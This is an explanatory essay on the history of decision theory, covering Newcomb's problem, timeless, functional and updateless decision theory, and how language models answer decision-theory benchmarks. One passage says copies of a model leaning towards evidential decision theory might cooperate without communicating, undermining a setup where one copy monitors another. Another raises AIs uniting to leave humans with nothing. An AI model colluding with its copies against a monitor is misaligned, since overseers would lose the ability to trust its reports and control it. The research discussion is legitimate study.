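In April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop telling people that rationalists should win. Some readers had taken him to mean that calling yourself a rationalist would get you everything you wanted, without effort and whatever your disadvantages. He had been thinking of people who keep losing and console themselves that they reasoned properly. If an agent you consider irrational outcompetes you "on a systematic and predictable basis", he wrote, you should reconsider what you mean by rational. One replacement slogan he considered was "Rationality is systematized winning", which makes it clearer that luck does not count. A lottery winner ends up richer than a neighbour who bought no ticket, but buying tickets is still not a good way to get rich.

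### Rewarding irrationality

Yudkowsky described taking both boxes as the "dominant consensus" in decision theory. Among philosophers as a whole, it is more popular than taking one box but is not a consensus. The LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* cites two PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. In one, about 39% chose both boxes. In the other, about 31% chose both, 21% chose one, and 47% gave some other answer.

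Defenders of taking both boxes have long had to answer the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis used part of it as the title of a 1981 paper. A common reply is that Omega rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that the irrational get rich. Readers often find this reply in Lewis's paper and in Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, but Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks Lewis, Gibbard and Harper were making a more careful claim. On this reading, Omega rewards people whom it expects to take one box, a choice that happens to be irrational, without checking whether anyone is irrational. Greene therefore thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem, without suggesting that Omega is biased against them.

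Another reply separates the choice from the disposition behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can agree that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still say that taking one box is irrational. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes the same distinction between a desirable disposition and a rational act. It also applies to Shulman's revenge case, where an agent benefits from being disposed to retaliate but not from retaliating.

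This position is consistent, but it has a strange consequence for someone designing an AI. The designer chooses the program before any predictor examines it, so even a causal theorist should write one that takes one box. She would then be rational to build an AI that she considers irrational. If she instead built it to follow the causal rule, the AI would have reason to rewrite itself. For the Institute's purposes, that was a serious problem with the rule, whatever the right answer is for a human who meets Omega without warning.

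A causal theorist could point out that Yudkowsky accepts, in his Alphabetical Box example, that an agent's wish to rewrite itself does not count against its old rule. He therefore needs a reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently.

### Paying for choices

Yudkowsky thinks that a decision rule can fairly be blamed for losing only when the reward depends on what people choose, regardless of how they reach that choice. Newcomb's problem meets this condition. You can take one box because of a theory, a hunch or a coin toss, and if Omega predicts that you will take it, you get the million. In the Alphabetical Box case, the superintelligence demands a particular way of thinking, and someone who picks the same box for a different reason gets no reward.

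Greene calls such problems "theory-extensional", meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the decision theory the agent uses. A demon who kills everybody who follows causal decision theory violates this condition, so the deaths are not evidence against the theory. Greene compares this to a trial of a flu treatment in which someone poisons all the patients who receive it. The patients given a placebo would do better, but nobody would conclude that the treatment does not work.

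Causal theorists can accept all of this and still deny that Omega pays for choices. Strictly, Omega pays for *forecasts* of choices. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 people take both, and Omega is right about 99% of each group:

| | Omega forecast one box | Omega forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Took only box B | 990 people got $1,000,000 | 10 people got nothing |
| Took both boxes | 10 people got $1,001,000 | 990 people got $1,000 |

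On average, the people who took one box got $990,000 and the people who took both got $11,000. But among people who received the same forecast, those who took both boxes always got $1,000 more. Yudkowsky compares everyone who took one box with everyone who took both. Joyce compares only people who received the same forecast, because they had the same money in front of them when they chose. Yudkowsky's advice to "pay attention to the money" does not specify which comparison to make.

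Comparing the outcomes of people who chose differently can also be badly misleading. In the gum example, chewers died far more often than non-chewers, even though chewing helped everyone who did it. If we copied the choice of the people who did best, we would give up gum. Yudkowsky would say that we can envy the non-chewers for their genes, which were mostly better. But Joyce says something similar about Irene, who had a full bank account before she made her choice. To treat the cases differently, Yudkowsky has to explain why a forecast of your choice should count as depending on that choice when a gene that influences it should not. The slogan about winning does not explain this, and his later theory was partly meant to do so.

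Another weakness of the fairness condition is that each side can define fairness in a way that favours its own answer. Suppose a second being gives a million dollars to anyone it predicts would take *both* boxes if they met Omega. Like Omega, it pays for a choice, regardless of the reasoning behind it. People who would take one box from Omega get nothing from this being, and they might well envy the choice that would have made them rich. We could rule out this case by requiring that the payment depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. But a causal theorist could then add that the payment must not depend on what anyone predicted, and Newcomb's problem would no longer count as fair.

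### Greene's experiments

Greene tries to give a principled reason for judging decision theories by how well their users do. He suggests treating decision theory as an experimental science whose experiments are thought experiments. A pharmacologist testing a drug varies the drug, holds everything else fixed, and measures the effect on patients. In Newcomb's problem, we have to decide what to vary.

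We could run an experiment that varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, because the act does not affect them. Taking both boxes would then earn $1,000 more. We could also vary the decision theory the agent uses. That experiment would start when the agent adopts the theory, before Omega examines her, so the theory would affect what Omega puts in the box. Agents whose theory tells them to take one box would tend to get $1 million. Both experiments measure cause and effect, so Greene thinks someone can support taking one box without giving up causal reasoning.

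This approach gives the right answer about smoking and gum. Giving people different decision theories would not change who had the gene, so a theory that told them to avoid gum would only make them worse off. Greene can therefore use success as the test without recommending that people copy whoever happens to be healthiest.

It also separates his view from evidential decision theory. Gibbard and Harper discussed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in box B before she chooses. If she can see the million, taking one box is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know, so evidential agents take both boxes, as causal agents do. Omega predicts this and leaves box B empty, so both kinds of agent tend to end up poor. Agents who would take one box even when they can see the money tend to get the million. Greene concludes that evidential agents succeed in the original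 problem for a reason that does not generalise. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who would take one box in the transparent version "insane".

The main difficulty is to find a theory that passes Greene's test. He considers three earlier attempts:

- David Gauthier proposed that if it was best at some earlier time to follow a plan, you should carry it out now. This gives different answers depending on which earlier time you pick. A plan to take one box was best before the forecast, but not after it.
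- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out plans that she actually made. If she first hears about the forecast when Omega puts the boxes in front of her, she has not made a plan, and she takes both.
- Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence at all. But an agent with no evidence does not know whether the forecast has happened yet. If she reasons causally and thinks there is less than about a 0.1% chance that it is still to come, she chooses a strategy of taking both boxes.

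The 0.1% figure follows from the payoffs. With a nearly perfect predictor, a strategy of taking one box earns about $999,000 more than taking both if the prediction is still to come, but $1,000 less if it has already been made. Greene mentions functional decision theory, a later proposal by Yudkowsky and his colleagues, as a possible solution because its recommendation does not depend on when the prediction is made.

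Greene does not claim that any theory does best in every fair problem, and he suspects that none does. A causal theorist can also object that Greene has changed the question, because Rachel, on her way to the bank, wants to know what to do and can no longer choose which theory the psychologist examined on Friday. Greene replies that rationality should not be a handicap. He thinks that if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the one who tends to do better is more rational. That is plausible, but someone who agrees with Joyce will say that Rachel and Irene did not have the same luck, because only one of them had a million dollars in the bank.

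### How language models answer

Researchers now put questions like these to AI systems. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. A typical one asks what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation. The other 130 ask what the model itself favours, such as whether it would take one box or two.

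Models have become very good at the factual questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. In 2024, Oesterheld and others had found that models that did better on these questions also tended to favour evidential answers on the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern in the company's recent models, and adds that both scores rise when a model does more computation before answering. The test compares only the causal and evidential theories, so a model that takes one box could be following either evidential decision theory or something closer to Yudkowsky's proposals.

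One practical reason Anthropic gives for running the test is that copies of a model that lean towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with each other without communicating. This could be a problem if a developer uses one copy to monitor another.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes a smaller, informal test of seven models current in early 2026. (A "thirder" answers one third to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.) All seven took one box in the standard problem. The writer then asked whether they would change their answer if box B held at most $1,001 instead of $1 million. An evidential agent should then take one box only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010.

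DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes. Kimi also switched. Grok calculated nearly the same values and still took one box, so at that accuracy it was not choosing by the evidential rule. The writer warns that the wording of the questions may have affected the answers, and suggests that the models may have learned one-boxing from human writing, including discussions on LessWrong. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence about which answer is right.

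Training can also change these answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for actions that lead to good results, and some researchers have argued that this could teach it to reason causally. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a test of this on Kimi K2.6. In the game used for training, a player and a near-copy each decide whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way.

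## Timeless decision theory, 2009–2010

In January 2008 Yudkowsky claimed to have a theory that recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem without giving absurd answers elsewhere, but he did not publish it. In July 2009 he called it "timeless decision theory" (TDT) in a LessWrong post about problems it could not solve. Someone on the Institute's summer project had asked for a piece of Friendly AI work that an outsider could take on and write up, and these problems were the only suitable work he could think of. He wrote that explaining the theory itself would take a long series of posts and that he had higher priorities. Dai replied that this was like Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

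On 13 August Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, saying he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. He also asked why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that his theory was mainly about "logical uncertainty", since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild the theory. The full paper followed in 2010.

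In 2009, Yudkowsky attributed the delay to the time the theory would take to write up. Dai recalled another reason in a 2026 discussion of whether the community's interest in decision theory had been a fluke. He said Yudkowsky had considered holding the theory back to test people's ability to do philosophical and Friendly AI research. According to Dai, Yudkowsky dropped hints on LessWrong and had the Institute's staff try to reconstruct the theory, and none of them got very close before Dai posted his own. This is one participant's memory of events some seventeen years earlier.

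### Causal graphs

The theory builds on causal graphs developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node in a graph stands for something that could turn out in different ways, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. If earthquakes set off burglar alarms, the graph has an arrow from "earthquake" to "alarm".

Hearing the alarm gives you reason to suspect an earthquake, but not if you set it off yourself. To represent this, Pearl deletes the arrows that lead into the alarm node, sets the node to "ringing", and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. This is known as surgery on the graph.

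An agent who follows causal decision theory can evaluate an option by setting the node for her act in a causal graph and recalculating only what lies downstream. In Newcomb's problem, she sets the act to "take one box". The forecast is not downstream of her act, so the contents of box B stay the same, and she concludes that she should take both boxes. Yudkowsky kept this method but applied it to a different node.

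### Logical uncertainty

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, rather than about facts you have not observed. For example, you know what 123 × 456 means, but you probably don't know the answer until you work it out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

An AI making a decision is logically uncertain about itself. Even if it has a complete copy of its code and input, which together determine its output, it does not know that output until it has finished computing it.

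Yudkowsky argued that causal graphs need a node for the unknown result of a computation. His example was two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know the exact physical state each one started in, but not the answer. In a standard causal graph, once you know all the causes of two events and neither affects the other, learning about one gives you no further information about the other. But if you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

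You therefore still did not know something that affected both calculators: the answer to 123 × 456, which is not a physical fact about either of them. Yudkowsky added a node for this answer, with an arrow to each calculator. The node behaves much like an ordinary cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator made an error.

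### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In practice the agent does the following:

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation.
2. She adds a node for the output of the computation she is using to make this decision.
3. She draws arrows from that node to her own act, to the acts of any copies of her, and to any predictions that depend on what the computation will output.
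4. For each possible output, she sets the node to that output by surgery and recalculates everything downstream.
5. She compares the expected utilities and chooses the output with the highest.

As a formula, the value of an output A is:

V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O if this computation outputs A)

"This computation" includes the calculation of V itself. Yudkowsky proposed writing the self-reference with Gödel's diagonal method, which also produces the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. The agent assumes each output in turn and works out what would follow. She does not need to predict her output by running a complete copy of herself, which would lead to an infinite loop.

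In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, Omega, the computation node has arrows to the agent's act and to Omega's forecast, which determines what is in box B. If the agent sets the node to "one box", box B is full with probability 99% and her expected payoff is 990,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", the probability is 1% and her expected payoff is 11,000, so she takes one box.

An evidential agent gets the same two numbers, but the two theories disagree about chewing gum. A timeless agent's computation does not affect whether she carries the CGTA gene, so her chance of carrying it is the same whether she sets the node to "chew" or "abstain", and she chews, as a causal agent would. The gene may have influenced what kind of computation she runs, but she takes that computation as given. What she knows about it may change her estimate of the chance that she carries the gene, but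 the estimate is the same for both outputs.

Yudkowsky argues that a forecast of your choice should count as depending on it, while a gene that influences the choice should not, because only Omega works out what your computation will output. His 2010 paper supports this distinction with an argument that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) repeats. A causal agent will accept a binding promise to take one box that takes effect before Omega makes its forecast. But in the smoking version of the gum problem, she will refuse a binding promise never to smoke, because it would not remove the cause of the cancer. So even a causal agent treats the two problems differently if she can plan ahead. She can still reply that the difference disappears once Omega has left.

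Yudkowsky also thought that surgery on the act could lead a causal agent to make bad forecasts. Suppose she hears that half of all players found a full box. If she sets her act to "both boxes" and leaves the chance of a full box at 50%, she expects $501,000, but people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average. A causal agent can avoid this mistake by taking into account what she already expects to do, but she will still take both boxes.

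The September 2009 LessWrong post *Decision theory* considers performing the surgery on the agent's physical "innards" instead. An agent who reasons this way also takes one box, because Omega scans her brain and would fill that box if her innards lead her to take it alone. But a copy of her on another planet has its own innards, so surgery on hers, unlike surgery on the computation they share, would not change what the copy does.

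### A game against a copy

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs for a player who faces an exact copy of herself:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal agent defects for the same reason that she takes both boxes. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

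A timeless agent facing a copy of herself models the decision as one computation node with an arrow to each player. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and earns her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and earns her $1,000. So she cooperates, even though she cares only about her own money and cannot physically affect the copy.

She does not cooperate with everyone. If her opponent is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, her computation has no influence on the paper, so she defects and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Most real opponents are somewhere between a copy of her and a piece of paper, and the theory has no rule for working out how far their choices depend on the same computation as hers.

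### Problems Yudkowsky could not solve

Yudkowsky claimed that his theory, with the graph set up correctly, solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, including Parfit's Hitchhiker. In that problem, a selfish driver who is excellent at reading faces finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay him $100 there. A causal agent would have no reason to pay once in town. The driver can tell this from her face, so he leaves her to die. Yudkowsky's agent would pay, so the driver would take her.

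In this story the driver responds directly to what you will do. Yudkowsky explained in his July 2009 post that the theory works only in such cases, or where symmetry guarantees that the other agent will do what you do. Suppose instead that another agent will cooperate only if you would cooperate *if and only if* it does. Your choice then depends on how its choice depends on yours, which depends on how yours depends on its choice, and so on. Yudkowsky did not know a general way to end this regress.

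He had another puzzle from Robin Hanson, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, which all six members of the new majority prefer. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who now have nothing, and those six can take a sixth each. Every majority can lose to another one. A commenter noted that cooperative game theory already had a name for this, an "empty core", but no really good solution.

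Hanson had used the example to suggest that AIs could not unite to change a constitution and leave humans with nothing, because any new agreement would also collapse. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that, and wanted a theory of what such agents would do. He also listed a coin-toss problem, now called counterfactual mugging, on which his theory gives an answer he considered wrong.

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a case where a causal agent does better than a TDT agent. Omega has several AIs that follow TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. You submit an AI to play the prisoner's dilemma with them, and Omega shows them your AI's source code. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

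If you submit a causal AI, each of Omega's timeless AIs is equally likely to meet yours or another timeless AI. Cooperating gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Defecting gives it 1, because every opponent will defect too. So Omega's AIs cooperate, and yours defects and gets 6. A timeless AI in its place would cooperate and get 5. You therefore do better by submitting a causal AI, even if you follow TDT yourself. If you had to play in person, you would want to turn yourself into a causal agent first.

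Dai thought this proved that TDT is not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed consistency only for problems where the payoff depends on the decision you make, and that Omega's AIs were responding to how your AI makes decisions. He also wondered whether timeless AIs might defect against everyone if you submitted a causal AI, which would leave you no reason to submit one. That would raise the question of which side commits first, which he could not answer either. His defence fits what he had claimed, but the restriction on that claim is serious because an AI that deals with other AIs will often meet opponents that respond to how it makes decisions.

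### Drescher's objection

Gary Drescher, who has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, had worked on these questions independently. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, included a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. In August 2009 he proposed a "metacircular" theory, in which an agent selects the action that implies, by its own system of inference, the set of facts it most prefers. (He later told a LessWrong reader that he considered both of these approaches inadequate.)

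In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, posted on 4 February, Drescher (2010) questioned what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky had told him that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher found a case in which this definition makes a digit of pi depend on what you choose.

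Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor infallibly simulates what you would do if you saw $1 million in the large box. It also picks a very distant digit of pi and checks whether the digit is zero. You know the digit's position but cannot calculate its value, so you give it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if *exactly one* of these is true: you would take only that box, or the digit is zero.

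Someone who would take only the large box does better on average. They find the million whenever the digit is not zero, which is 90% of the time, and can take the $1,000 from the small box the other 10% of the time. Their average is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100. Someone who would take both boxes finds the million only 10% of the time, and averages 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000.

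Suppose a timeless agent sees the million. She knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds, so the digit is zero if she takes both boxes and not zero if she takes one. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her choice, so it changes with that choice when she does the surgery. The million is there in either case, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Because the predictor foresees this, agents like her find the large box empty 90% of the time.

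Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. He preferred to fix it by distinguishing what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by observation. She knows about the link between her choice and the digit only because she looked in the box. The graph should therefore have one arrow from her choice to the box and another from the digit to the box. Surgery on her choice would then change what is in the box but not the digit.

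Drescher doubted that this distinction could be maintained. If a computer running a theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether you have learned this by mathematics or by looking at a screen. He also asked what the arrows between mathematical facts were supposed to represent. If Yudkowsky had a reliable way to find out which mathematical facts control which others, he could use it to solve the decision problem directly.

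Yudkowsky then suggested that once a computation has had a physical effect, anything the agent learns from that effect should go on the physical side of the graph, downstream of the computation. He admitted that this rule looked a bit ad hoc, but thought it also solved another problem. Suppose Omega simulates you and an Agent X and tells you that you will both make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Your choices would then match only because you are going to defect, and cooperating would not change what is on the paper. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that if Omega is right, you can only both cooperate or both defect, so you should cooperate.

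In both cases, the agent's answer depends on where someone draws the arrows in the causal diagram. A philosopher who invents a puzzle usually describes its causal structure, but an AI would have to work it out for itself. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general method for this, particularly when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly. He still considered his theory an improvement on causal decision theory, whose defenders simply assumed that they knew what would happen after each act.

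Dai thought the underlying problem was harder than Yudkowsky made it sound. Nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a single unproved mathematical statement, let alone measure how strongly the outputs of two different programs were correlated. In his example, two similar agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. After running the simulation, the second agent has no logical uncertainty about the first agent's move, so from its point of view their choices are no longer correlated. It therefore defects, and the first agent, expecting this, defects too.

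In another exchange, a commenter complained that "artists ship" and Yudkowsky had not. Yudkowsky replied that Dai and others had understood the theory from what he had posted. Dai said he had understood enough to get research ideas, but not to look for flaws. A reader who got stuck reconstructing the theory could not tell whether the mistake was his own or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky conceded he could not describe the logical part of the graph as rigorously as Pearl had the causal part, and he refused to add Greek letters to make it look more formal than it was.

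### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares published a successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. In their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, and nobody would imagine one of them getting a different sum while arithmetic stayed the same. Similarly, an FDT agent does not imagine that her choice could differ from an accurate prediction of it.

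The main change from TDT is that FDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy. In the same exchange, Abram Demski thought FDT included TDT as a special case, but Bensinger thought it was never meant to. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, thought the 2017 paper was mainly an attempt to persuade philosophers to identify with an algorithm instead of a physical object.

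The difficulty about arrows remained. To evaluate an option they will not choose, FDT agents have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they could conclude that box B would be empty if they took both boxes, and also that it would contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares needed another way to reason from impossible suppositions but did not supply one. Schwarz notes that they acknowledged this as the main open question for their theory.

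Schwarz also thinks the theory gives absurd advice. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never face such a situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because the blackmailer, an extremely good predictor of people, would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses. He replies that you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you do now will change that.

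FDT's advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose paying costs $1, ruin costs $1 million, and the blackmailer misjudges a fraction e of people. Someone who always refuses expects to lose 1,000,000e dollars, while someone who always pays expects to lose 1 − e dollars. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. When FDT recommends refusing, very few people who would refuse are blackmailed, but any who are lose $1 million to save $1.

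Schwarz's "Procreation" case involves no predictor. You are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 90, and never existing 0, and there is a 50% chance that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, you get 90. If it recommends not having them, there is a 50% chance that you were never born, so your expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A causal agent, who knows that she already exists, has no child and gets 100.

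One defender replied on Schwarz's blog in January 2019 that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictions are perfect. A perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who follows FDT. In Procreation, if every ancestor followed FDT, the first one had no FDT-following parent and would have chosen to have no children, so nobody would exist to face the problem. If the predictions are imperfect, these cases are possible but rare, and FDT still does better on average.

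Schwarz replied that he had meant the imperfect versions, which involve nothing impossible. He accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he admitted he could not prove this. He could not see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

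A LessWrong user, dxu, defended FDT differently, arguing that to predict what you will do, the blackmailer has to consider a hypothetical version of you who is being blackmailed. The person in Schwarz's story might be that hypothetical version, in which case refusing would prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz was sure he was the real version and did not see why the hypothetical one should matter to his choice. Neither reply gives a causal theorist much reason to change her mind. Like Joyce and Yudkowsky on Rachel and Irene, the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice from within the situation or to count the situations that the agent's way of choosing helped her avoid.

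Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had agents with different decision theories compete in a simulation and reports that FDT performed well. The simulation tests average success in a population, where Schwarz had already conceded that FDT does well. Schwarz also suggested that causal agents could achieve this success if they were given different goals. An agent that cares as much about its copy as about itself will cooperate with the copy, and pride can deter blackmailers as the desire for revenge deters attackers in Shulman's example. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises in practice. This solution was less attractive to the Institute, which wanted to let an AI keep whatever goals its designers had given it.

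Dai did not endorse the 2017 version either, although it drew on his work. Soares recalled that Dai disliked its emphasis on causal graphs and on supposing the impossible, and that this was one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author. As Soares remembered it, Dai hoped for a theory in which the agent treats "my algorithm outputs A" as an uncertain mathematical statement and uses ordinary conditional probability to work out what else would be true. Soares had tried to make the paper's definitions general enough to allow for this.

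Such an agent would not need to be given a causal graph, but she would need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. She would also have to condition at the right time. In Drescher's problem, if she looks at the million and then conditions on taking both boxes, she will infer that the digit of pi is zero and make the same mistake as the timeless agent. If she compares her options as they stood before she looked, taking one box is worth $900,100 and taking both is worth $101,000, so she correctly takes one. The theory Dai posted in August 2009 makes the comparison at that earlier point.

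## Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory, 2009–2010

In March 2009, five months before Dai posted his theory, Vladimir Nesov described a problem in which an agent does better on average by ignoring something it knows. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Omega never lies and can work out exactly what you would have done. You will never meet it again and will get nothing for paying.

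Dai and some later writers swap the two sides of the coin, which makes no difference to the problem. In Nesov's version, tails is the side that costs you money. Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A commenter on the post said that Korff had already described much the same case, quoting a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. But Nesov's version started the debate on LessWrong. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, from July 2009, calls the reaction the biggest hornet's nest its writer had ever seen on the site. Nesov had asked whether giving up the $100 would be "an example of winning", and LessWrong credits him with noticing that Yudkowsky's slogan could be read as advice not to pay.

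### Why an agent that updates refuses

When Omega asks for the money, you already know that the coin landed tails. If you update on this in the usual way, you assign heads a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Causal and evidential agents therefore both refuse. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in practically all parallel quantum worlds, to rule out the idea that copies of you in other worlds might collect the $10,000.

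The same agents might have agreed to pay if asked earlier. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* works out when they would have agreed, assuming that Omega predicts people by scanning and simulating them. Before the scan, a causal agent would bind herself to pay, because her promise would also cause the simulation to pay. After the scan but before the toss, her promise can no longer affect the simulation and would only cost her $100 half the time, so she values it at −$50 and declines. An evidential agent would promise at any time before she learns how the coin landed, because she treats her promise as evidence about what the simulation does.

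Both rules are therefore reflectively inconsistent on this problem. If you knew about the game in advance, you could sign a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing to pay Omega. After tails, you would then pay the $100 to avoid the fine. But in Nesov's problem you first hear about the game after the toss. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky argued that someone who expects to play again should pay to improve her chances in the next round, and causal decision theory seems to recommend the same. Nesov ruled out repeated play by making the offer unique.

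Timeless decision theory has the same problem, because a timeless agent also updates on the result of the coin flip before comparing its options. In July 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision despite knowing. But he had no good way to formalize how a decision made in one state of knowledge could determine what to do in another.

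### Dai's program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the agent as a program, S, that turns an input X into an output Y, and the physical universe as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y on input X, the larger program receives Y wherever it calls S with X, and this affects the rest of its run. The choice of Y also affects the runs of programs that contain a different subroutine logically certain to give the same output as S, such as a predictor's simulation.

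S does not know which program the universe is, so its designers give it a list of candidates and a utility function, U, that scores how all of them run. S usually cannot trace every program in full, so Dai assumed that it has a "mathematical intuition" module, which estimates how likely the possible runs are for each choice of Y.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the rule more exactly. Let E be a list containing one complete history for each program, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs run in that way if S returns Y on input X. The expected utility of returning Y is:

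EU(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

S returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary agent would also use X as evidence, ruling out every history in which she does not receive X and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. S uses X only to identify which calls its answer will affect, and it leaves the other histories at their original weight. Those histories usually don't affect the choice, because they add the same amount to the value of every option. They matter when something in them depends on what S *would* return if it received X. The theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because it has no separate step for updating.

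Dai wrote the mugging as a short program. With the coin changed to match Nesov's version, it works like this:

1. The AI starts with $100.
2. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", the AI loses $100.
3. If the coin lands heads, the program calls a function that predicts what S would return on the input "tails". If the prediction is "give $100", the AI gains $10,000.

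S receives the input "tails" and compares its two possible answers:

- Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

An updateless agent therefore pays, because a policy of paying has a higher expected value than a policy of refusing, by the $4,950 in Nesov's calculation. Paying is still better if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

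The rule also handles Shulman's revenge case. An updateless AI would retaliate after an attack, because an enemy that can see this policy in the AI's code will not attack. The AI therefore does not need to give itself a desire for revenge.

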